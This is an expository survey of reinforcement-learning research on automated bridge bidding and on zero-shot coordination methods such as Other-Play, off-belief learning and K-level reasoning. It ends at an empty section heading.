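Yeh and Lin (2016), in *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that human systems are weaker than they could be because people have to memorise them. Simple rules are easier to remember, but a hand can fit two of them. In SAYC, for example, a hand with 16 points, five spades and no very short suit fits both the 1NT opening and the 1♠ opening, which shows at least 12 points and five spades. Expert partners learn to resolve such conflicts by practising together for years. A program that copies the written rules has the same conflicts but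 hasn't had the practice needed to resolve them. Two programs don't need simple rules, so they could share a much more detailed set.

*Contract Bridge Bidding by Learning* (Ho and Lin, 2015) makes a similar argument and adds that relying only on human rules limits what a program can achieve.

Human systems also change, so the current ones may not be final. Tian and colleagues cite the 2♥ opening, which used to show a very strong hand with hearts. It now usually shows a weak hand with long hearts, because such hands are more common and the bid makes it harder for the opponents to find their best contract. Players took a long time to make that change, and a program can try many more alternatives.

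### How much an auction can convey

Once you have seen your own 13 cards, your partner can hold any of about 8.1 billion hands. Suppose the opponents always pass and your side ends up in 4♥. There are 17 lower bids, and the partners can use or skip each one, so there are 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible auctions if the dealer opens. Even if each auction described a different set of partner's hands, each set would contain about 62,000 hands on average. You also have to use the auction to describe your own hand, so you learn even less about partner's.

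The choice of opening bid affects how much room is left.

| Opening bid | Possible auctions that end in 4♥ |
|---|---|
| 1♣ | 65,536 |
| 1♠ | 8,192 |
| 2♣ | 2,048 |
| 2♥ | 512 |
| 3NT | 4 |

Each step up in the bidding halves the number of sequences still available, so an efficient system should use the lowest bids for the most common types of hand and the highest bids for rare ones. A system that uses 1♣ for hands with clubs and 1♠ for hands with spades does not follow this principle closely.

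But the count overstates what a pair can use. Partners who bid 3♠ to exchange information can no longer stop in 2♥, and opponents' bids leave the pair with fewer bids to choose from.

### Learning from random deals

Ho and Lin gave their program no human bidding to copy. They generated 100,000 random deals and set aside 20,000 of them for validation and testing. The opponents always passed, so only the two partners bid.

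Double-dummy results provided a score for every possible contract on each deal. Each contract's penalty was the difference between its score and the best contract's score, converted into IMPs, and ranged from 0 for the best contract to 24. The program used only the final contract's penalty to judge every bid that had led to it.

The program stored its system as a tree, with a branch for each auction. At each point in the tree, it estimated the reward for each possible bid from the number of points and the number of cards in each suit. During training, it chose the bid with the highest value of

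estimated reward + α√(2 ln *T* / *T*ₐ),

where *T* is the number of examples used so far at that point, *T*ₐ is the number in which it chose bid *a*, and α controls how much it explores. The second term is large for bids it has rarely tried. Ho and Lin wanted the program to explore new bids without choosing them at random, because a partner cannot learn anything from a random bid.

A bid's meaning can develop from a small accident. Suppose the opener happens to choose 1♣ slightly more often with hearts. The partner's estimates then start to favour heart contracts after 1♣. This makes 1♣ more rewarding for hands with hearts, so the opener uses it for them more often. In the finished system, a 1♣ opening showed 9 to 19 points and four to six hearts.

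The best version had an average cost of 2.96 IMPs per deal, almost the same as WBridge5. The average was 3.83 for a method that let one player choose the contract without hearing from the other, and 1.90 for one with access to both hands. The learned system therefore closed almost half of that gap.

It did about 1 IMP per deal better than WBridge5 when the best contract was below game, but about 1 IMP worse when the best contract was a game and about 4 IMPs worse when it was a *slam*, a contract to take 12 or 13 tricks. Ho and Lin suggest that it had too few game and slam deals to learn from. They also caution that opponents often bid when the best contract is low, so its advantage on those deals may depend on opponents who always pass.

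### Deep Q-learning from the cards

Ho and Lin's program had no human bidding rules, but it still relied on counting points and suit lengths, as human players do. Yeh and Lin removed those counts too. Their neural networks received the bids so far and 52 numbers, one for each card, which were 1 if the player held the card and 0 otherwise. The opponents still always passed, and the pair could make at most five bids between them, counting an opening pass.

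Yeh and Lin used 140,000 deals. For each pair of hands, they dealt the other 26 cards to the opponents five times and averaged the double-dummy scores for each contract. This made the reward depend less on one lucky arrangement of the opponents' cards. As before, the penalty was the difference in IMPs from the best contract. An illegal bid carried a larger penalty than any legal one, so the networks also learned the rules of the auction during training.

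The method is a form of *Q-learning*, in which a program learns a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *s*. It uses a separate network for each turn in the auction. In ordinary Q-learning, the network for the first bid would learn from the value that the second network gives to its best reply, which in turn depends on the third network's estimates, so errors can accumulate. Yeh and Lin instead completed the auction with the best bid of each later network and trained on the actual cost of the final contract. With up to four bids, this reduced the average cost from 2.88 to 2.70.

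Their results also support Ho and Lin's point about random exploration. When the program chose a random bid 10% of the time during training, its cost was 2.87, compared with 2.76 with no deliberate exploration and 2.70 with the method that favours rarely tried bids.

WBridge5 had a cost of 3.00 on the same test deals, so the learned system did about 0.3 IMPs per deal better. Yeh, Hsieh and Lin acknowledge in the later journal version, *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that the comparison is not entirely fair. WBridge5's system reserves some bids for competing with opponents, and the opponents never bid in this test.

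The four-bid limit leaves only 834 of the 131,072 auctions that reach 4♥ after the dealer opens. Allowing a fifth bid raises the number to 3,214 but did not reduce the cost, which was 2.74 with five bids and 2.70 with four. The program evidently conveyed far less information than the available auctions allowed, and the difficulty of learning seems to have limited it more than the number of auctions did.

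### Starting with human openings

Yeh and Lin also tested whether human rules make a program bid worse. They fixed the opening bids to those of SAYC and let the program learn all later bids. The cost rose from 2.68 to 2.80, or to 2.78 when they left out SAYC's weak openings, which are meant to obstruct opponents. They took this as a hint that human systems may limit a program.

In the journal version, Yeh and colleagues found less of a disadvantage from using human openings. They tried three human systems and varied how strongly the opening rules guided training. With weak guidance from the natural system Natural-5542, the cost was 2.71 with four bids and 2.72 with five, compared with 2.70 and 2.74 without human openings. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. Training the networks to predict human measures of hand strength as well as costs helped slightly.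 The results suggest that making a program follow human openings strictly can hurt, but using them as a loose guide need not.

### The full auction

In real bridge, the opponents also bid. Tian, Gong and Jiang trained a bidder for this setting in 2019, before their work on joint policy search. According to *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024), this was the first claim of a strong bidder trained entirely by self-play, with no human game data.

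It used an *actor-critic* method, in which one part of the network proposes calls and another predicts the result. When a result is better than predicted, the calls that led to it become more likely. All four players learned by self-play, so the opponents' bidding developed alongside the partners'.

Their 2020 agent used the same network design and the same description of the game. The input is 267 bits that encode the player's cards, who has made each bid, which bids have been doubled, which sides are vulnerable and which calls are legal. It includes no point count or description of any human convention. The 2020 agent's reward was the difference in IMPs between two tables that bid the same deal, using double-dummy results for the play.

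The 2019 bidder beat WBridge5 by 0.41 IMPs per deal, but over only 64 deals. If the results varied as much from deal to deal as in the team's later test of 1,000 deals, the standard error would be almost 0.9. The match is therefore weak evidence of which bidder was stronger, but it shows that a program could learn to bid in the full auction without human examples.

### Changing both partners together

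Self-play can leave two partners stuck with a worse system, as the transfer example showed. Even if transfers earned 140 points and natural bids earned 110, a pair using natural bids would lose points if only one partner switched.

*Joint Policy Search*, which Tian and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for changes that improve the result only when both partners make them. It divides the effect of a joint change between the points where a policy changes, because recalculating the whole game for every combination would take too long.

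Each such point is an *information set*, which contains all the situations that a player cannot tell apart. When the opener hears 2♦, the information set includes every hand the responder and the opponents might hold, given the opener's own cards and the auction. For each complete situation *h* in a set, the method calculates

π′(*h*) × [ Σₐ σ′(*a*)*v*(*ha*) − *v*(*h*) ].

Here π′(*h*) is the probability of reaching *h* under the new policies, and σ′(*a*) is the new probability of choosing action *a*. The expected score from *h* under the old policies is *v*(*h*), and *v*(*ha*) is the expected score if the player takes action *a* there and everyone then follows the old policies. Tian and colleagues call the result the *policy-change density*. It is zero wherever the policy stays the same, and its sum over the changed information sets equals the total change in expected score.

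In the transfer example, where the pair scores −150 if the opener passes 2♦, the two changes contribute as follows.

| Change | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Responder bids 2♦ instead of 2♥ | −150 − 110 | −260 |
| Opener bids 2♥ over 2♦ instead of passing | 140 − (−150) | +290 |
| Both | 140 − 110 | +30 |

The responder's change looks terrible by itself because the calculation assumes the opener still passes, but the opener's change makes up for it. This calculation covers only one deal, while the method adds up the effects over all the hands in each information set. If responders with long diamonds also kept bidding 2♦, the opener's new reply would be bad for them, and the total might be negative.

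The search first calculates the expected score and the probability of reaching each situation under the old policies. It then changes one player's action at an information set, moves to an information set that can follow, and tries each action there. It continues to a chosen depth, adding up each information set's contribution to the change in expected score. For each combination of actions, it only has to recalculate the probabilities of reaching each situation. It keeps the combination with the highest total, or leaves the policies alone if no total is positive. In a purely cooperative game small enough to list in full, this search can never lower the pair's expected score.

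Tian and colleagues tested Joint Policy Search on a game in which one player receives a number from 0 to 127 and sends seven binary signals. The other player then guesses the number. Any code that gives each number its own sequence of signals solves the game. With *counterfactual regret minimisation*, a standard method that improves each player's choices separately, the guess was correct 85% of the time on average. Adding Joint Policy Search raised this to 100%. An actor-critic method reached only 2%.

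### A small game of bridge

Tian and colleagues also made a small bridge-like game with two suits, hearts and spades. In the four-card version, each player is equally likely to have any number of hearts from zero to four, and the rest of their cards are spades. A contract at level *k* succeeds if the pair has at least 4 + *k* cards in the suit, and it earns 2^(*k*−1) points, so a successful 4♥ contract earns eight. A failed contract loses one point at any level, and the pair scores zero if both players pass immediately.

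The following table shows the system from one of their best solutions. Each cell is an auction, without the final pass.

| Hearts held by player 1 | Player 2 has 0 | Player 2 has 1 | Player 2 has 2 | Player 2 has 3 | Player 2 has 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1♠ 2♠ 3♠ 4♠ | 1♠ 2♠ 3♠ | 1♠ 2♥ 2♠ | 1♠ | 1♠ 2♥ 2♠ 4♥ 4♠ |
| **1** | Pass 2♠ 3♠ | Pass 1♠ 2♠ | Pass | Pass | Pass 1♥ |
| **2** | Pass 2♠ | Pass 1♠ | Pass | Pass | Pass 1♥ 2♥ |
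| **3** | 1♥ 1♠ | 1♥ | 1♥ | 1♥ 2♥ | 1♥ 3♥ |
| **4** | 1♥ 1♠ 4♥ 4♠ | 1♥ | 1♥ | 1♥ 2♥ 3♥ | 1♥ 3♥ 3♠ 4♥ |

Many of the bids are natural. Player 1 opens 1♠ with four spades, 1♥ with at least three hearts, and otherwise passes. Player 2 raises 1♥ to 2♥ with three hearts. Player 1 then knows that the pair has at least six hearts and bids 3♥ with a fourth heart.

Other bids would puzzle a newcomer. When player 1 opens 1♠ with no hearts, player 2 may still reply 2♥, which can show either four hearts or two hearts and two spades. Player 1 then bids 2♠, which is the right contract if player 2 has two spades.

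When both players have four hearts, player 1 bids 3♠ before 4♥ despite holding no spades. The 3♠ bid has no practical benefit, because player 2's 3♥ reply has already shown four hearts and player 1 could bid 4♥ immediately for the same score. An invented system can therefore contain arbitrary, unnecessary bids as well as useful signals.

The scores in the 25 cells add up to 46, an average of 1.84. Two players who saw each other's cards could score 52, an average of 2.08. Most of the difference comes from deals where the pair bids although no contract can succeed, or stops at too low a level. For instance, the system loses a point when one player has four hearts and the other has none, but opening with those hands lets the pair reach the valuable 4♥ and 4♠ contracts on other deals.

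Over 1,000 runs, counterfactual regret minimisation averaged 1.62 alone and 1.71 with Joint Policy Search. Both methods sometimes reached 1.84, the best known score, so joint search made bad systems less common but was not essential for finding a good one here.

### From the small game to bridge

Real bridge has too many situations to list, so Tian and colleagues used a version of the search that works from samples. They first trained a bidder by ordinary self-play, then ran the search in a small share of its training games. At a chosen point, the search considered a player's call, an opponent's next call and the partner's reply. It changed the two partners' calls together and kept the opponents' policy fixed. For each combination, it completed the auction 25 times by sampling calls. The best combination went into the network's training data. Unlike the original search, this version has no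 guarantee that it never makes the pair worse.

The experiment compared joint search, which changed both partners' bidding together, with a search that changed only one player's call and with continued training without search. Each bidder then played as a team against ten bidders that had trained separately. With search in 5% of the training games, the joint version won by 0.66 IMPs per deal. The one-player search won by 0.37 and continued training by 0.27, with standard errors of 0.11 to 0.13. This is reasonable evidence that changing both partners together helped.

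When both partners tried random new calls in just 0.1% of cases, their score against an older bidder fell from 2.99 to 2.43 IMPs per deal. The benefit therefore seems to come from choosing changes that fit together rather than from merely exploring at the same time.

### What the invented bids mean

To find out what their bidder's openings meant, Tian and colleagues examined the hands with which one of their best models made each opening. Yeh and colleagues also published tables of openings for their own system and for Ho and Lin's. The numbers below are ranges of points, and "balanced" means that no suit is very short or very long.

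| Opening | SAYC | Ho and Lin | Yeh and Lin | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1♣ | 12+, 3+ clubs | 9–19, 4–6 hearts | 11+ | 10+ |
| 1♦ | 12+, 3+ diamonds | 8–18, short spades, 4–6 clubs | 10+, 5+ hearts | 8–18, fewer than 4 hearts and 4 spades |
| 1♥ | 12+, 5+ hearts | 12–23, no long suit | 12+, 5+ spades | 4–16, 4–6 hearts |
| 1♠ | 12+, 5+ spades | 10–19, 4–6 spades | 16+, balanced | 4–16, 4–6 spades |
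| 1NT | 15–17, balanced | Not used | 12+, 6+ diamonds | 12–17, balanced |
| 2♣ | 22+ | 0–17, long clubs | Not used | 6–13, 5+ clubs |
| 2♥ | 5–11, 6+ hearts | 0–13, long hearts | 18+, 5–6 spades | 8–15, 5+ hearts |

Yeh and Lin's system looks the least like SAYC. Opening 1♦ shows hearts and 1♥ shows spades, so each bid shows the next suit up, as a transfer does. Its 1♣ opening covers a wide range of hands and resembles the one in *Precision*, a human system in which 1♣ usually shows at least 16 points with any suit. Both systems use the lowest opening for hands that may take many bids to describe.

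The program's openings of 2♣ and 2♥ seem natural partly because Ho and Lin let it continue the auction only after one of the five lowest available calls. Any opening above 1♠ therefore became the final contract, so it made sense for the program to open 2♥ on hands suited to hearts as trumps.

Tian and colleagues' bidder faced active opponents, and its openings are the closest to human ones. Its 1♥, 1♠, 2♣ and 2♥ openings all show the suit they name, and its 1NT is similar to SAYC's. Tian and colleagues describe the system as semi-natural, with very aggressive openings. A player can open 1♥ with only four points and four hearts, while SAYC requires 12 points and five hearts. Its 1♣ does not promise clubs, and its 2♣ is an ordinary bid with clubs, whereas 2♣ in SAYC shows a very strong hand.

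The resemblance suggests that natural bidding may be more than a human habit. If an opponent can intervene at any time, a partnership benefits from having already named a suit that could become trumps. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not test it directly, since the three programs also differed in their learning methods and in how many bids they could make.

These tables also leave out most of each system. In Tian and colleagues' table, a hand with 12 points and five hearts fits both 1♣ and 1♥, and a reader cannot tell which the network would choose. The tables do not explain what the later calls mean either, and Tian and colleagues found that a typical auction lasted six to 15 rounds.

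To check whether the partner could understand a learned bid, Yeh and Lin added outputs to the network that estimated the partner's points and the number of cards in each suit. In one example, a player had five spades, two hearts, three diamonds, three clubs and five points. After two calls from this player, the partner's estimates were 5.1 spades, 2.3 hearts, 2.3 diamonds, 3.2 clubs and 5.0 points. In another example, the player had five diamonds and the estimate was only 3.0. The five published examples show that the calls conveyed a good deal of information to a network trained on the same system, but not that a human partner could interpret them.

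### Partners who have not learned the system

The main objection to an invented system is that it is useless to a partner who does not know it. A person who knows only SAYC would think Yeh and Lin's 1♥ opening showed hearts, and might raise to 4♥ when the opener has long spades. Even another self-taught program might not understand the bid. Tian and colleagues' ten separately trained bidders were opponents, so their results do not show how well any two would have done as partners.

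Supporters can reply that in many pairs, both partners can know the invented system. Two copies of a program can share it automatically, and a serious human pair can study it together, as experts already do with their own detailed systems. Tian and colleagues hope their method might suggest new ways for people to coordinate and help them abandon an inferior convention.

This reply is stronger for machines than for people. If an invented system does better because its rules are too detailed to memorise, a human pair cannot get the full benefit. They would need a simpler version, which might lose some of the advantage. A single useful idea, such as a new meaning for 2♣, would be easier to adopt, but its value could depend on the rest of the system.

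Ho and Lin, Yeh and Lin, and Tian and colleagues did not test their bidders with human partners. An expert did partner Lockhart and colleagues' bidder, but that bidder was trained to follow SAYC. The studies of self-taught bidders do not report any expert pair adopting a bid from one. The idea of computer-designed bidding for people dates back to at least 1983, when Torbjörn Lindelöf published *COBRA: The Computer-Designed Bidding System*, which Yeh and Lin cite.

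## The case for signals a stranger could work out

A bidding system, whether invented or copied from humans, only helps if both partners use it. Some programs will meet partners whose conventions nobody can predict. *Zero-shot coordination* means playing well with a new partner without prior agreement. Researchers who study it argue that an agent in this position should avoid any convention that has an equally good alternative, because a stranger cannot work out which one the agent chose.

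*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of driverless cars from several firms, which have to deal with each other in unfamiliar traffic every day. The firms do not train their cars together, but they can agree on a training method that each applies separately, and that method needs to make the finished cars compatible.

### The lever game

Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and one is worth 0.9. If both players pull the same lever, the pair scores its value, and otherwise they score nothing. The players have no shared names or positions for telling the 1-point levers apart.

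In a game where two players score only if they pull the same lever, nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Two agents that learn together by self-play will settle on one of the 1-point levers and score 1.0. If each is then paired with an agent from another training run, the two have a one in nine chance of having settled on the same lever, so they average 0.11. They would have scored 0.9 if both had pulled the 0.9-point lever.

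*Other-Play* is a training method that leads agents to the 0.9 lever. It relies on the *symmetries* of a game, which are ways of relabelling its situations, actions and observations that leave the rules and scores unchanged. Swapping two 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping a 1-point lever with the 0.9 lever is not. Self-play maximises *J*(*A*, *B*), the expected score when the partners follow policies *A* and *B*. Other-Play maximises

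average of *J*(*A*, φ(*B*)) over all symmetries φ,

where φ(*B*) is the partner's policy after a relabelling. If both agents always pull the same 1-point lever, the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the policy is worth only 0.11. Relabelling never affects the 0.9 lever. If each agent pulls it with probability *x* and otherwise pulls a 1-point lever, the average is

0.9*x*² + (1 − *x*)²/9.

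This is 0.11 when *x* is 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when *x* is 1. In the experiment, Other-Play agents scored 0.9 both with their own training partners and with agents from other runs.

The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the partner reasons the same way. Paired with a self-play agent, an Other-Play agent would score nothing, while an agent that guessed among the 1-point levers would average 0.11. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that an agent trained to do well with a population of self-play agents would guess this way. Designers therefore still have to agree to use Other-Play, though they don't have to agree on a lever.

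### Relabelling the colours in Hanabi

Swapping the colours in Hanabi leaves the game unchanged, so the five colours have 5! = 120 symmetries. The ranks have none, because players must play the cards in order. During training, Hu and colleagues showed each agent its own random recolouring of every game. Two agents could no longer agree that a yellow hint meant "discard your oldest card", because a card yellow to one might be green to the other.

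Researchers added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder, a strong self-play method, and trained 12 agents with four network designs. They also tried an extra task in which each agent predicted whether its own cards were safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
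| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play greatly improved cross-play scores and barely lowered self-play scores. Card prediction alone improved cross-play slightly more, perhaps because it encouraged agents to rely on the literal content of hints. The agent trained with both also did better with human partners than a self-play agent.

Recolouring cannot remove a convention that treats all colours alike. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". The choice of the fifth card rather than the first was arbitrary, but changing the colours leaves the rule the same. The agents with the simplest networks were almost fully compatible, while those with larger networks found more strategies of their own and scored lower in cross-play.

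A later test was less encouraging. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, added Other-Play to three self-play methods and trained ten agents with each. The average cross-play score fell for all three, from 13.6 to 11.9, from 7.7 to 6.1 and from 14.1 to 11.4, though only the last drop exceeds two standard errors of the difference. Scores also fell by one to two points when the partners came from other self-play methods, which is less surprising because those partners use conventions that depend on colour. Other-Play's benefit in Hanabi so seems to depend heavily on the method and networks it is added to.

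### Symmetries that the designer misses

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries. They are easy to see in Hanabi, but Treutlein and colleagues note that finding them in general is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which is to decide whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes.

In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) found signs of a missed symmetry in OvercookedV2, a cooking game in which one agent sees the recipe and the other has to infer it from what its partner does. Earlier researchers had relabelled the ingredients and reported a cross-play score of 47. Benintendi and colleagues used the same relabelling but centred each agent's view on the agent instead of using a fixed map, and the score rose to 117. With the fixed map, agents had formed conventions about places in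 the kitchen, which relabelling the ingredients did not affect. The higher score was not clearly better than the 104 achieved without Other-Play, since the standard errors were 11 and 18.

*High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need a list of the game's symmetries. It gives agents a large reward for keeping their choices random during training, then has them take their most likely action in play. In Hanabi, cross-play scores were high and almost equal to self-play scores. But in a toy game and in Yokai, another cooperative test, agents were fully compatible yet played extremely badly once the reward for randomness was large enough to make every run reach the same policy.

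### Ties between equally good policies

Even a complete list of symmetries may not be enough. Treutlein and colleagues describe a game with two identical levers and two rounds. In each round, the pair scores 1 if the players pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

The players can only guess in the first round, so they match half the time. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever, and either plan guarantees a match in the second round. If they miss, they guess again. Both plans average 0.5, and Other-Play rates them equally. But if one player repeats and the other switches, every match in the first round leads to a miss in the second, and the average is −0.5. In the experiment, training produced both plans about equally often, so randomly paired agents would average zero, the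 same as pulling levers at random throughout.

A rule that ranks policies can break the ties. Treutlein and colleagues trained up to 32 policies, used a neural network with fixed random weights to give each one a number, and kept the one with the highest number. Separately trained agents then achieved close to the best possible score. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that this approach solves the problem as Hu and colleagues posed it, in which designers share a training method but no labels.

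But the designers now have to use the same random network, which is another arbitrary convention. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the problem needed a new definition. They suggest letting designers share general ideas, such as a preference for simple policies, but not code, parameters or random seeds. A preference for simplicity would favour repeating over switching. They admit that the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague.

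In some games, players have no basis for choosing one option over another. Benintendi and colleagues had two agents privately choose one of five cards, with a point for choosing the same one. Other-Play agents matched only at chance level, even with their own training partners, because they could not tell the cards apart or see what their partner was doing. Agents that could see which card their partner was attending to, and had learned to use this, matched with agents from different training runs 82% of the time.

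### Reading past actions as random

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) instead controls what an agent infers from its partner's past actions, which doesn't require any symmetries.

It starts with a level-0 policy that chooses among the legal actions at random, whatever cards it holds. To find the level-1 policy, the agent works out which hidden situations are likely if every past action came from level 0. It then values each action *a* as

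*Q*(*a*) = Σₕ *b*(*h*) × *v*(*ha*).

Here *b*(*h*) is the probability of the hidden situation *h* under that assumption, and *v*(*ha*) is the expected score if the agent takes action *a* in *h* and everyone follows level 1 from then on. A level-1 agent therefore learns nothing from why its partner gave a hint in the past, but it expects its partner to make good use of the literal content of any hint the agent gives later, so it still has a reason to give hints.

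Level 2 repeats the calculation with level 1 in place of level 0. Suppose your partner points out your only red card, and the cards you can see imply a 30% chance that it is safe to play. A random player would be equally likely to give this hint whether the card was safe or not, so at level 1 the chance remains 30%. But suppose a level-1 partner would give the hint 60% of the time if the card was safe and 10% of the time if it wasn't. At level 2, the chance becomes

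0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%.

The hint now means "play this card", although nobody agreed on that meaning. A level-3 player reads hints as if a level-2 player had given them, and so on.

Hu and colleagues prove that each level has exactly one solution, given the level below and a fixed small amount of randomness in the choices. The proof works backwards from the last move, where the best choice depends only on beliefs that are already fixed. The best move before it depends only on those beliefs and the last move, and so on to the start of the game. Separate training runs should therefore arrive at the same policy.

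### The cat and the dog

A small game shows what the first level does. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can turn a light on or leave it off, neither of which changes the score, or lose 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal too. She can also end the game and gain 1 point. Otherwise, Bob either guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and gains 0.5.

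Self-play agents used the light as a code and scored 10. About half the runs used the opposite code from the rest, so when agents from different runs were paired, they scored 10 with some partners and −10 with others.

At level 1, Bob learns nothing from the light. A guess would be worth zero on average, so he declines to guess and the pair gets 0.5. Alice can get 1 by ending the game, but removing the wall gives 10 − 5 = 5, so she does that. All the level-1 agents did this and scored 5 with every partner.

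If Bob always guesses, and the chance that he shares Alice's code is *p*, using the light earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) points on average. This is more than the 5 points from avoiding the code only if *p* is above 75%. An agent that always avoids the code gives up 5 points whenever its partner shares it.

### What each level gains and loses

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained five agents at each of four levels. They paired these agents with two others that had their own conventions, one signalling mainly with rank hints and the other with colour hints.

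| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With the rank signaller | With the colour signaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | Not comparable | 4.05 |

The rank signaller was itself one of the Other-Play agents, so that method's score with it would not be a fair comparison.

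Level 1 scores about three points less in self-play than agents that use conventions, because it relies only on the literal content of signals. But it does almost exactly as well with agents from other training runs as with its own copies. It can identify both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays. For about another 28%, it can identify only the rank, typically when a card of that rank is safe in any colour.

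Level 2 recovers most of the lost points and is better with every partner in the table. The later levels gain much less in self-play, and the gap between self-play and cross-play grows from 0.07 at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4. They also do better with the colour signaller but worse with the rank signaller, so they seem to develop a style that suits some partners more than others. In theory each level has a single solution, but small training errors can build up from one level to the next. In the cat-and-dog game, the higher levels differed between runs.

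Fukushima and Puphal also compared expected and actual failures for these agents. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes level 1's beliefs as the trained counterpart of the literal calculation, and level-1 plays indeed failed only 1.6 percentage points less often than literal content predicted. The difference rose to 21.7 points at level 5, and to 40.3 points for cards played right after a colour hint. Conventions therefore return at higher levels, but none of the agents learned to use hints that point to a different card, as people do in the finesse.

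The proof that each level has one solution applies only when players take turns. Simultaneous moves can be treated as turns in which neither player sees the other's choice, but this doesn't help in the lever game. The second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so each 1-point lever seems worth 0.1 and the other lever 0.09. The second player then picks any 1-point lever, the first has to guess which, and the pair averages 0.11. Other-Play solves this game, but off-belief learning can rule out conventions that Other-Play misses, such as using any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

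### K-level reasoning

*K-level reasoning* also builds up from a random player, but each level learns to play as well as possible with the level below, so its partner's future actions, as well as the past ones, come from that lower level. This makes the first level much weaker. Alice has no reason to remove the wall if Bob will act at random, so she ends the game for 1 point. Hu and colleagues found that agents trained with a closely related method did this at level 1, then settled on arbitrary light codes at higher levels.

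Early attempts to use K-level reasoning in Hanabi did badly. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that much of the problem came from training one level at a time. A level-5 agent trained this way scored 22.8 with the level-4 agent it had learned from, but only 17.0 with level-4 agents from other runs. It lost all its lives in about 20% of games with the unfamiliar agents, compared with 0.4% with the familiar one.

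When they trained all the levels at once, the two scores were 23.5 and 23.2. The partner's policy kept changing during training, so an agent could not rely on the partner's exact habits and had to use literal content more. They then trained one more agent to play well with all the levels, and it scored 23.3 in cross-play. That is only slightly below level 4 of off-belief learning, and the method needs neither a list of symmetries nor a simulator that can restart the game with different hidden cards.

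### Language models as strangers

Language models can play a game from a written description without training for it, so two of them may share no training method. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave several models the cat-and-dog game and told them they would play with other models. Most pairs scored well below the 5 points they could have earned by removing the wall. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that any code for the light was arbitrary, then turned it on to mean a cat. GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog and described this as the natural convention.

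Models did not reliably share a code even with copies of themselves. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time in the original game. When the instructions said that its partner was a copy of itself, this fell to about 5%, and it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall, but did so less often when the researchers renamed the signals or translated the game into German. Newer models gave mixed results. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

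When Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models the same written principles for playing with strangers, the models consistently took the safe 5 points. The principles serve the same purpose as the shared training method in Other-Play. They also face the problem that Treutlein and colleagues identified, because they resemble an agreed convention more closely as they become more specific.

### Strangers at the bridge table

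None of these studies covers bridge, so we can only infer how well their methods would work there. Other-Play would probably change very little. The suits have a fixed order in the auction, so swapping hearts and spades is not a symmetry because it would change which bids are legal. Transfers and natural bids are not relabelled versions of each other either, so a pair trained with Other-Play could still learn whichever it came to first.

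The rules of bridge allow a player to bid 2♦ with any hand, so a level-1 bidder trained with off-belief learning would learn nothing about partner's cards from the bidding. It would still tend to bid suits that it wanted as trumps, because any bid may become the contract. In the earlier example, the responder with six hearts and three points would have a reason to bid 2♥. A level-1 opener with 16 points would ignore this bid and expect partner to hold about a third of the remaining 24 points, which is eight instead of three, so it might well bid too high. A level-2 opener would infer that the responder wanted hearts as trumps, and could pass.

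Natural bidding is the human convention closest to a signal that a stranger could work out. A transfer would be unlikely to develop through level-by-level reasoning, because no player at a lower level would bid 2♦ to show hearts.

Natural bidding is not as safe as removing the wall, because a partner who plays transfers will misread the natural 2♥. The responder could avoid any misunderstanding by passing 1NT, but the pair has only four certain tricks there and needs seven. If the opener is likely enough to play transfers, the transfer is the better choice, even though the convention is arbitrary.

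The assumption that partners have no agreement also fits casual play better than tournament play. Tournament partners normally agree on a system beforehand, and even strangers who meet online can often settle on SAYC. But every agreement has gaps, and a program that bids by a human system could fall back on natural meanings in auctions the partners have not discussed.

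## The case for partners that adapt or agree a convention first

Human bridge partners usually agree on what 2♦ means before the first deal, by asking each other whether they play transfers. In the earlier example, a responder who did not know the opener's convention could average as little as −6 points, compared with 110 for a pair that shared one. Asking can therefore gain a pair up to about 116 points on that deal. A program could gain as much if it knew several conventions and could either identify its partner's or agree on one before play.

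### Conventions as groups of compatible policies

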